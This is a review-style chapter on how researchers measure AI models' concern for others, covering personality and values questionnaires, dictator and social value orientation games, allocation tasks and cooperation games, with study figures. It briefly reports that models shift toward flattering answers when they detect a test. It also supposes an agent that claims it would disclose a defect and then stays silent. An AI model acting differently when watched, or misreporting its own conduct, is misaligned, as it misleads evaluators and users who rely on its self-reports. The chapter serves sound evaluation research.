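Balanced wording does not remove the bias toward attractive answers, however. A model that always picks the more attractive answer will agree that it is compassionate and deny that it feels little sympathy, just as a kind person would. It therefore passes the consistency check and gets a high alpha on a balanced scale. The alphas of 0.76 to 0.96 that Han and colleagues report for their value items could equally reflect stable values or a consistent tendency to pick answers that look good.

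Models seem to detect when they are being tested and to give more desirable answers as a result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Salecha and colleagues, in which answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model received more of the questionnaire. The shift was larger in more capable models. Presenting each statement in a new conversation prevents this build-up, though a single statement may be enough for a model to recognise the test. Training is a plausible cause, since developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer.

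Bodroža and colleagues thought social desirability could not explain much of their result. They had included a scale that detects people who exaggerate their own goodness, and only Llama 3 scored clearly above the human average on it. But that scale is also a questionnaire, so a model could avoid endorsing the rather extravagant claims in it and still choose the attractive answer everywhere else.

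### Layout and wording

The order of the answer options should not change a model's answers to a questionnaire. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and counted how many answers stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options. On the sexism questionnaire, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept 19% of its answers, compared with the roughly 17% it would have kept by picking at random among the six options.

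Other changes had less effect. Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers when a colon before the answer became a question mark. When Jung and colleagues reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 people. Option order is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because a researcher can ask every question in both orders and average the answers, as Han and colleagues did. Averaging makes the score steadier, but for a model like Qwen 2.5 7B the score would still measure very little.

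### Different factors in models and people

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, and treats each group as evidence of one underlying factor. An item's loading is roughly its correlation with the factor. In human data, the items in the Big Five questionnaire form five clean groups. Agreeableness items, for example, load on one factor and barely on the other four, and the reverse-keyed ones load with the opposite sign.

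Sühr and colleagues ran this analysis on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, collecting 100 completed questionnaires per setting. Factor analysis needs answers that vary, so they varied them, mostly by assigning each model many different personas. None of the models produced the five groups in any setting. Only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and only to a limited extent.

This is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that a test works the same way in two populations. Under invariance, a person and a model with the same level of agreeableness would be equally likely to give each answer to each item. Without it, a score of 4.3 doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person, so the comparison with human averages in the table above has no sound basis.

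Personas are no substitute for a sample of independent models, so the five factors may have failed to appear partly because of the personas Sühr and colleagues chose. The choice of personas may also partly explain a good alpha, which some researchers take as evidence that the scale works. Jung and colleagues left both alpha and factor analysis out of their study for this reason.

### Fifty models and forty-five questionnaires

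Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, tested whether each questionnaire measures its own trait in models. If so, a model's empathy score would do little to predict its scores for mindfulness or need for certainty. They tested 50 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The 45 questionnaires covered personality, emotion, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being, and the researchers sent each of the nearly 1,400 statements in a separate request.

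Every model answered under three sets of instructions. The first was neutral and did not specify who was answering. The second told the model to answer as a typical human would, and the third told it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the human experience in question. About 7% of the neutral requests produced no usable number.

The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, a weighted sum of the answers. They based the weights on the main pattern in the models' answers, not on the human scoring key. They then applied principal component analysis to the table of 50 models by 45 scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the next, and so on.

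The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. If the questionnaires had been unrelated, the first would have explained less than 10%. Scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which measures empathy, had a correlation of 0.946 with the first component, which therefore accounts for about 89% of the variance in empathy scores between models. The correlations for questionnaires on mindfulness, difficulty controlling emotions and HEXACO personality were all above 0.92. These correlations are slightly inflated because each questionnaire is one of the 45 used to calculate the component.

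To interpret this component, Plisiecki and colleagues first compared the vocabulary of the statements. Statements at its high end tended to use words for bodily symptoms and distress, though vocabulary explained only about 7% of the variation between statements. They then compared instructions. When all the models were told to answer as a typical human, disagreement among them fell by about 61%, with especially large drops on statements about mental imagery, inner speech and feeling another person's pain. A score built from the statements where disagreement fell correlated with the component at 0.864, although both used the same neutral answers.

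For the third check, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 statements on six properties. Statements about inner life tended towards the high end of the component, and statements that would make a person look good tended more strongly towards the low end. The standardised weights for these two properties were 0.23 and −0.41, with all six considered together. The six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in where statements fell on the component, so most of it remains unexplained.

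The best-supported reading is that models differ in how willing they are to claim experiences and how far they favour flattering answers. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that training after the first stage causes this, because developers want models to be agreeable but not to pass themselves off as human. They have no direct evidence, and models from the same company often score very differently. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, on a range with a top score of 8.05.

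A questionnaire can produce an orderly-looking result even when its statements are meaningless. One of the study's 45 questionnaires consists of eight statements about intelligence, with the word "intelligence" replaced by the meaningless word "gavagai". Its leading factor explained 27.9% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 24.6% for the empathy questionnaire. Short questionnaires tend to give higher figures, but the figure for a valid measure of empathy should still be clearly higher than the figure for a meaningless questionnaire.

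### What this does to empathy scores

Suppose two models could each be Maria's agent, and both would tell Tom about the worn brake. When asked whether they can almost feel the pain of an unhappy friend, one answers 1 because it is a computer program, and the other answers 5 because a kind person would. Their scores are opposite even though they would treat Tom identically. A published ranking of models by empathy may largely reflect differences like this one, and the lowest-ranked model may be the one most careful about what it claims.

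Reversing the ranking would be equally wrong. The direction of each questionnaire's score in the analysis was arbitrary, so the sign of the 0.946 correlation has no meaning. The correlation does not show whether models that claim more inner life are more or less empathic.

An evaluator still using the questionnaire can separate statements about feelings from statements about habits, such as considering both sides of a disagreement before deciding. A model can answer the statements about habits without claiming or denying that it has feelings. The evaluator can also repeat the questionnaire under different instructions. If a model's score rises sharply when it is told to answer as a typical human, its score under neutral instructions probably reflected its self-image. For the same reason, the profiles that Bodroża and colleagues collected by telling models to pretend to be human partly describe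 how the models portray people.

### Questionnaire answers and likely replies

People are more likely to ask an assistant what to do about a friend than to ask it to rate its own benevolence, so its character shows, if anywhere, in its reply. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reused the Value Portrait replies to compare how models rate themselves with how they are likely to reply. They gave eight open models standard questionnaires on values and personality. Then, without asking the models to judge anything, they calculated how likely each model was to write each of the five replies to a query. A model got a higher benevolence score if it was more likely to write the replies tagged with benevolence.

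| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short values questionnaire | 0.74 |
| Likely replies and long values questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Likely replies and short values questionnaire | 0.28 |
| Long and short personality questionnaire | 0.77 |
| Likely replies and long personality questionnaire | 0.26 |
| Likely replies and short personality questionnaire | 0.11 |

The models differed widely around these averages. The rank correlation between likely replies and answers to the short personality questionnaire was 0.90 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.80 for Gemma 3 27B, though with only five traits to rank, small changes can shift these figures a lot. Power ranked higher in all eight models' likely replies than in their answers to the long values questionnaire.

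Song and colleagues think models answer questionnaires coherently because they can tell which trait each item measures. An item about having "a forgiving nature" clearly points to agreeableness, while a dilemma about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend involves the same trait without hinting at it. When the researchers asked models to identify the trait behind an item, the accuracy score (where 1 is perfect) averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for replies to the dilemmas.

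They then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in a model's answers explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. So recognizing the traits probably accounts for a good part of the coherence in models' answers to the personality questionnaire, but it is unclear whether the same is true of the values questionnaire.

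The likely replies are an imperfect standard too. GPT-4o wrote them, and the probability of an exact text depends on its length and phrasing as well as the values it expresses. The gap remained after correcting for length. But the replies are noisy indicators even for people. When Song and colleagues checked them against human ratings, the intended value explained only 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. Nobody can infer a model's likely replies from its questionnaire scores, but a low correlation with such a noisy measure does not prove that the questionnaires measure nothing.

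### The case for asking anyway

Unlike most tests of how agents behave, questionnaires are cheap and can use the same wording in every laboratory. Some expected relationships between scores also hold up. Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and studies of people predict. This is only modest evidence that the questionnaires measure what they are meant to, because a shared tendency to give acceptable answers could produce the same correlation.

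A better argument for using the questionnaires is that the answers may track what training has taught a model to say about itself. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the questionnaires, scores for prosocial traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the models' likely replies, they rose in seven and fell in five. On this evidence, the questionnaires detected a real effect of training, mainly on self-description. A developer could run the same items on every new version and notice when the self-description shifts, even without knowing how the shift relates to the model's behavior.

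What an agent says about itself also matters in its own right, because users may rely on it. If Maria asks her agent whether it would mention a defect to a buyer, she may use the answer to decide whether to tell Tom about the brake herself. If the agent says yes and then keeps quiet, it misleads both her and Tom.

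## One-sided choices: how models divide money and other benefits

The dictator game is the cleanest simple test of regard for others because the recipient cannot respond, so generosity cannot be strategic. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as motives that could still explain it.

The test is odd for a language model, because a model has no use for money. If its own payoff has no weight in the weighted sum, even slight concern for the recipient should lead it to give everything away. Giving everything away would therefore be weak evidence of altruism, though in practice most models keep half.

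An equal split is hard to convert into a welfare weight, because the weighted sum never favours a gift between nothing and everything. As *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out, a researcher has to add something to the formula to explain one, and the weight then depends on the addition. Suppose a model gives away $5 of $10:

- If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, for example U = √kept + w × √given, the best gift satisfies given / kept = w². A $5 gift then means that w = 1.
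- If the chooser dislikes unequal shares, for example U = kept + w × given − g × gap, each dollar given narrows the gap by $2 until the shares are equal. A chooser with w = 0 will then give $5 as long as g is above 0.5.

The same gift implies equal concern for the recipient under one formula and none under the other. The second formula may describe a real model. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a g of about 0.54 for Gemma, an open model from Google, based on its play in ultimatum games. Gemma also accepted any positive offer. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, which is the reverse of Gemma's pattern.

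### Dictator games with models

Early experimenters often gave the model a persona and watched how its generosity changed, as Ma did in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*. A team at the University of Passau thought researchers first needed to find out how much the answers varied when nothing important had changed. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote ten neutral wordings of the same request and gave each one to eight models ten times. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 mini, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All are now old, and several are small.

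In the standard version, the researchers asked models to divide $10 and used the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before the conversation) "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers then changed one element at a time, trying eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice.

Most models typically chose an even split, whatever the prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave the recipient most of the money, while Qwen tended to keep it. People give away about 28% on average.

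The models also responded differently from people to the size of the sum. People tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows, presumably because giving the same share costs them more, but Gemini gave a larger share. There is no obvious reason for a model that cannot spend the money to follow the human pattern, and one that does may be imitating people.

Gemini was also far more generous when the unit was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". Both names mean the same thing, so the difference can't reflect concern for the recipient. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split in nearly all conditions, which makes their answers more reliable but not necessarily more altruistic.

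Short system prompts had little effect on most models, but longer ones, which the researchers took from published copies of the prompts companies use in their own products, sometimes had a large effect. DeepSeek's prompt made several other companies' models, including Gemini and GPT, much more generous, while Claude's prompt had little effect on any of them. Maria's agent will run under a developer's prompt that she will probably never see, so its generosity in a laboratory may not carry over to her bicycle sale.

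Changing one word in a persona prompt can change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to divide 100 units of money. It gave away an average of 46.4% under a neutral prompt, 49.1% as a "generous" decision-maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. The "selfish" Llama gave nearly as much as the average person, and the "generous" one gave barely more than it did under the neutral prompt. If the neutral result reflected moderate altruism, one would expect the "generous" prompt to raise the average well above half. Instead, half seems to be the most the model ordinarily gives. The paper also identifies internal features that shift these amounts.

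### SVO scores obtained from models

The SVO slider offers more varied choices than the dictator game, and researchers began giving it to models in 2023. At first they mainly wanted to know whether a model could act out a value on request. Zhang and colleagues told eight models of that period, including GPT-4, Claude and several small open models, to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, and compared each score with the ideal score for that type. Nearly all the models did well when told to be prosocial and worse when told to be altruistic or competitive. GPT-4 came closest to the ideal scores overall.

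One transcript from that study shows how a score can mislead. A model in the altruistic role was given a slider item that let it choose how many coins the other person received, from 15 to 85, while it kept 85 regardless. It chose 50 and explained that it was giving the other person 85 coins and keeping only 50, so it had confused the two columns. Its low score came from this misreading, which the researchers could detect only because they had asked for reasons.

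The more recent scores come from Saponara and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen 3.5, all with reasoning switched off. They did not assign any values for this part of the study. In every condition, each model's average score fell between roughly 8 and 37 degrees, the same range where human scores cluster.

Within that range, the scores depended on the prompt. One prompt asked the model to choose what it preferred as a participant, and the other asked it to predict, as an expert, what a participant would prefer. Scores tended to be higher under the expert prompt. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing as a participant and as prosocial when predicting as an expert, so it predicted that people would choose more generously than it did in the same role.

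Reversing the order of the nine options tended to lower the scores, although GPT-5.4's score rose. A preference for options near the top of the list could explain the lower scores. A model that always picked the first option would score 30.5 degrees in the original order, which counts as prosocial, and 14.7 degrees in the reversed order, which counts as individualistic. An evaluator who used only one order could therefore put such a model in either category without learning anything about its concern for others. Averaging the two scores would give about 23 degrees, just inside the prosocial range, so the evaluator should also report the difference between them.

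### Estimating a weight from several exchange rates

A dictator game offers one exchange rate, a dollar for a dollar. Varying the rate makes it possible to estimate w. Suppose a model can give up $10 so that someone else gains a larger or smaller amount, G. Under the weighted sum it should do so when w × G exceeds 10. A researcher asks ten times at each of four values of G and gets these invented results:

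| Other person's gain (G) | Times the model gave up $10 |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0 of 10 |
| $20 | 3 of 10 |
| $30 | 7 of 10 |
| $40 | 10 of 10 |

The model switches from mostly keeping to mostly giving at about $25, so w is about 10 / 25, or 0.4. In the bicycle sale, a delegate that gave Tom's interests this weight would offer delivery.

The answers at $20 and $30 are inconsistent, however, and a strict weighted sum does not allow for that. Economists add a rule for errors, in which the chance of giving rises smoothly with its advantage:

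P(give) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (w × G − 10)))

Here k is the precision of the choices. At k = 0 the model gives half the time regardless of the stakes, and at a high k it almost always picks the option it values more. With w = 0.4 and k = 0.42, the formula predicts about 1, 3, 7 and 9 gifts in the four rows, which is close to the results.

The researcher has to estimate w and k together. Suppose the only data were 2 gifts out of 10 at G = $20. If k is 0.5, the formula gives w = 0.36, or moderate concern. If k is 0.1, it gives w = −0.19, or spite. Those ten answers fit both readings equally well. Testing several exchange rates resolves the problem because w determines the rate at which the model switches and k determines how sharply it switches. It also helps identify a model that sometimes answers at random. A model with w = 0 that ignores the question 40% of the time will give in about 2 out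 of 10 cases at every exchange rate, and this flat pattern distinguishes it from a model that cares a little.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) applied this approach to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave each model fifteen sets of choices, ten of them established tests. Some options also affected the environment by donating to a cause or retiring a pollution permit. Their formula splits the weight on money into a share a for the other person and 1 − a for the chooser, so w equals a / (1 − a). It has separate terms for the gap between the two payoffs and for the environment, and allows for imprecise choices and random answers.

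Without a persona, all three models counted a dollar for the other person about the same as a dollar for themselves (an *a* of about one half, or a *w* of about 1). They put almost no weight on the payoff gap and a high weight on the environment. In three cooperation games, the same method gave an *a* near zero for every model, so a weight measured from one-sided choices should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

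### Compromise in paired decisions

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) fitted a social weight to 764 people and 800 agents who had done the same task. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B with a short persona that made them cautious, neutral or bold about risk. In each round, two partners privately chose a location from 1 to 9. Higher-numbered locations offered a larger reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and both received the same points.

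| Group | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Weight at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.41 | 22% |
| All agents | 0.21 | 0.49 | 42% |

The agents gave their partners less weight on average than people did, but both groups varied so much that many agents scored above the typical person. The agents' scores also depended on the pairing, averaging 0.39 when a cautious agent worked with a neutral one and 0.00 when a bold agent did.

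These figures are not comparable with the w in the weighted sum, because both partners always got the same payoff and nobody could give up points for the other's benefit. The weight in this task describes how far someone moved towards the location they expected their partner to choose, which is closer to compromise than to altruism. Okada and colleagues also fixed the precision of choice at the same value for everyone. If the agents chose more or less consistently than people did, that difference may have affected the estimated weights.

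### Whether an equal split is only a convention

The most obvious explanation for the even splits is that models have learned that half is the proper answer. Text about sharing is full of equal divisions, and developers reward answers that raters find acceptable. Einwiller and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that models rely on fairness as a safe answer. A model's stated reasons don't show whether this is right. DeepSeek gave more reasons when it proposed an even split than when it favoured one side, but it could have learned the reasons along with the answer. Yan Leng, who measured the social preferences of eight models with Yuan Yuan, stresses in McCombs School of Business' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot’s Bad Behavior* that the "values" a model mentions while deciding are simply strings of text.

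Exchange rates can separate the possibilities here too. Besides the ordinary dictator game, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 versions in which the recipient got a quarter of each unit sent, or four times as much. They wanted to see whether changes to the model's internal features had the same effect in other games, but the design is also well suited to testing the convention. With 100 units to divide, different rules lead to different gifts:

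| Rule the chooser follows | Recipient gets a quarter | Recipient gets the same | Recipient gets four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Make final payoffs equal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Make the total as large as possible | 0 | any amount | 100 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary game, in the middle column, is the only one in which the first three rules can all lead to the same gift. It is also the version researchers use most.

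The choices that Abels and colleagues collected include many where equal shares would greatly reduce the total. The three models generally favoured the larger total, whoever received it. The weight on the payoff gap would have been well above zero if they had strongly preferred equal shares, but it was not. This suggests that the even splits may come from a convention combined with some regard for the other person. A chooser with w = 1 has no preference among the possible divisions of $10, because the total is always $10. A weak habit of splitting things evenly is then enough to decide the division, but not when an even split would reduce the total.

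This account may not fit every model. The three models that Abels and colleagues tested are newer than those in the Passau experiment. Nobody has shown that the same model splits $10 evenly out of habit and drops the habit when it becomes costly. The estimate for Gemma's play in ultimatum games also points to a strong dislike of getting more than the other player, though Gemma was answering a different kind of question.

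An experimenter can also make an even split impossible. *Sparks of Rationality* describes a dictator game with pots of $5 to $15 in which the model may give only whole dollars. Six of the eleven pots are odd, so even the most equal split leaves one side with an extra dollar. The researchers were studying emotion and found that reasoning models gave more after sadness was induced, as people do. The same game could be used to study the convention of splitting evenly, by recording who gets the extra dollar. A model that merely aims for the middle should keep it about half the time.

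### Models that allocate among other people

An agent that assigns appointments, shifts or grants need only weigh the recipients' interests against each other. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a choice among allocation principles, such as keeping everyone's outcomes as equal as possible or maximizing the total benefit.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators of tasks to twelve recipients, each a smaller language model. The allocator assigned math problems and factual questions one at a time and received feedback on whether the recipient had succeeded. Each task counted as a work opportunity for its recipient. Strong recipients succeeded more often, so giving them most of the tasks raised output but left the others with little work.

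The researchers measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so a score of 1 means everyone received the same number of tasks. They measured efficiency as the number of successes relative to the cost of the answers. The overall score is fairness times efficiency. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
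|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025), ranked first | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ranked fifth | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Grok 4, ranked 16th | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High, ranked last | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the best record so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

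Random choice did better than all but five of the models. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random choice but produced more output, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most of them strongly favour efficiency. This fits the low weight that models gave to payoff gaps in the one-sided choices. But the models were also poor at achieving the efficiency they seemed to favour. Grok 4 did worse on both fairness and efficiency than a rule that picked whoever had received the fewest tasks. The allocating model could see only the three most recent rounds, so it may have neglected some recipients because it couldn't tell they had been left out, rather than out of indifference.

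The recipients were also software and gained nothing from the work. The overall score depends on a judgement about how much equality is worth, which people would dispute. The separate figures for fairness and efficiency are more useful than the ranking, as is the finding that simple threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations fairer and less efficient. That finding means an allocator's balance between the two is easy to shift.

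### The same choice for the model, a user and strangers

None of these experiments measures how Maria's agent would trade her money against Tom's. To measure that, a researcher would have to give a model the same choice three times, with the payoffs going to the model itself, to a named user and to strangers. No published experiment seems to make all three comparisons. Saponara and colleagues come fairly close by asking the model both to choose for itself and to predict someone else's choice, but predicting a person's choice is different from deciding on that person's behalf.

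Research on people shows why the version with strangers is useful. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) compares law students who divided money between themselves and someone else with MBA students who redistributed money between two workers. For some of the MBA students, each dollar taken from the better-paid worker raised the other's pay by 50 cents. About 78% of the law students put their own income first, so it was hard to tell whether those who gave little cared about efficiency or about themselves. The MBA students had no money at stake, so their choices did not have this ambiguity.

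There is also some evidence about what the public expects of a model that divides a user's money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 in whole pounds was. Half rated a person's decision, and half rated the decision of a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, but people rated the model's offers as less appropriate overall. A model that divides a windfall evenly is therefore following a norm that people apply to models too, though the user may have wanted something else.

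The missing experiment could use the exchange rates from the worked example, with one party losing $10 and the other gaining G:

| Version | Who loses $10 | Who gains G | What w compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model | A stranger | The stranger with the model's imaginary payoff |
| User | Maria | Tom | The counterparty with the principal |
| Strangers | Person A | Person B | Two people with equal claims |

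A model that counts two strangers equally should have a w of 1 in the last version. A lower w would show that the model dislikes taking money from anyone, prefers to leave things as they are or favours whoever comes first in the prompt. Any of these would also distort the other two versions, so the researcher needs the last version as a baseline. The researcher also needs to test both option orders and several wordings for the same reason. The user version also has to state what Maria wants.

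Suppose one model had a w of 1 with strangers, 1 when dividing its own money and 0.4 when acting for Maria. The first two figures would suggest that it treats its own payoff like a stranger's, and the third that it favours its principal but still gives Tom some weight. A second model with the same first two figures, but a w of 1 when acting for Maria, would give Tom, who had answered an advertisement, as much weight as her. Many users would think that too generous with their money. An ordinary dictator game, which tests only how a model divides its own money, could give the same result for both models.

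## Cooperation games: what models do when others can respond

The recipient in a dictator game cannot respond, but the counterparties Maria's agent deals with usually can. Tom, for example, can refuse an offer, return a favour or leave a bad review. In games where the other player can respond, researchers usually report a cooperation rate, the share of choices in which a model did what benefits the pair or the group. This rate is easy to measure, but it doesn't show why the model cooperated. The model may give weight to the other player's payoff, or it may expect to earn more by cooperating. It may also have learned from its training text that cooperating is the right answer in a prisoner's dilemma, or have failed to notice that defecting earns more.

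### How a selfish player comes to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In a single round, a player with a welfare weight w above one half therefore cooperates and a player with w = 0 defects, regardless of what they expect the other to do.

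Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The other player uses a "grim trigger" strategy, which means that it cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player with w = 0 who always cooperates can expect a total of

2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10

and one who always defects can expect

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 1 + … = 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7

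So the selfish player cooperates, as it would whenever the chance of another round was above one half. An observer who saw only these rounds could not distinguish it from a player with w = 1. If its partner always defected, the selfish player would defect too.

Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that selfish players can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of selfish play, if they are likely enough to meet again. Selfish players can also get stuck in mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium, so a low cooperation rate in a repeated game doesn't prove indifference either.

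### Reasoning and cooperation in older models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether models cooperate less when they reason before answering. The title comes from the disputed hypothesis that people are generous on impulse but become selfish when they stop to think.

They began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, in a public goods game. Each of four players held 100 points and either kept them or put them in a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 50 of its 100 points and the other three players gain 150 between them, so contributing is worthwhile if w is above one third. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking it to reflect on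 its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials of each game per model. Each pair came from one company and included one model with explicit reasoning and one without.

| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
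| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96 | 93 |

In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning model cooperated far less than its counterpart. Claude barely changed with reasoning in the two cooperation games, although it gave less in the dictator game, and DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the model. The models in a pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so the first experiment, which compared GPT-4o with itself, is cleaner evidence that reasoning itself has an effect.

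DeepSeek V3's results suggest that giving in a dictator game may not reflect concern for the other player. The model gave a stranger nearly half of its points, yet refused 97 times out of 100 to give up 100 points so that a partner would gain 200. A model that gave weight to the other player's payoff would be more willing to make the second sacrifice than the first. DeepSeek V3 may have been avoiding an outcome in which it had nothing and its partner had 300, but a habit of splitting things evenly explains the pattern at least as well.

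Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more, and the group's cooperation rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but the more o1 players a group had, the less everyone earned. GPT-4o's near-perfect cooperation rate in the single-round game evidently did not reflect a fixed policy of cooperating with everyone.

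In a second set of games, models could spend points to punish another player. In one, the model had given its partner 50 points and got nothing back, and it could spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the other, the model was a bystander who saw one player take from another, and it could punish the taker at the same rate. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials when it was the victim and in 98 when a stranger was. The reasoning model o1 punished in 4 and 59, respectively. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than theirs in the bystander game.

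Under the weighted sum, spending 6 points to take 30 from someone makes sense only if w is below −0.2, which would count as spite. Spite hardly fits a model that punishes on a stranger's behalf and rarely punishes wrongs against itself, so punishment needs a separate score. A delegate may also be punishing with the money of the person it acts for, and Maria may not want to pay to punish a rude buyer.

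*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would build and pay for enforcement themselves. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, then contributed up to 20 tokens. In the human experiment that inspired the study, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases.

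The figures for OpenAI's o3-mini in that study complicate the story about reasoning. The model contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning went with higher contributions. But at the high setting it earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 every agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment token takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. Nothing else in the game destroys value, so punishment must account for the loss.

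### The 2026 evidence

The models in those two studies are now old, and the split between reasoning and other models has largely disappeared in newer ones. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including those that did not reason. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

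The same models cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, whose own past actions are visible | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with the past actions of earlier partners also visible | 0.23 |
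| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
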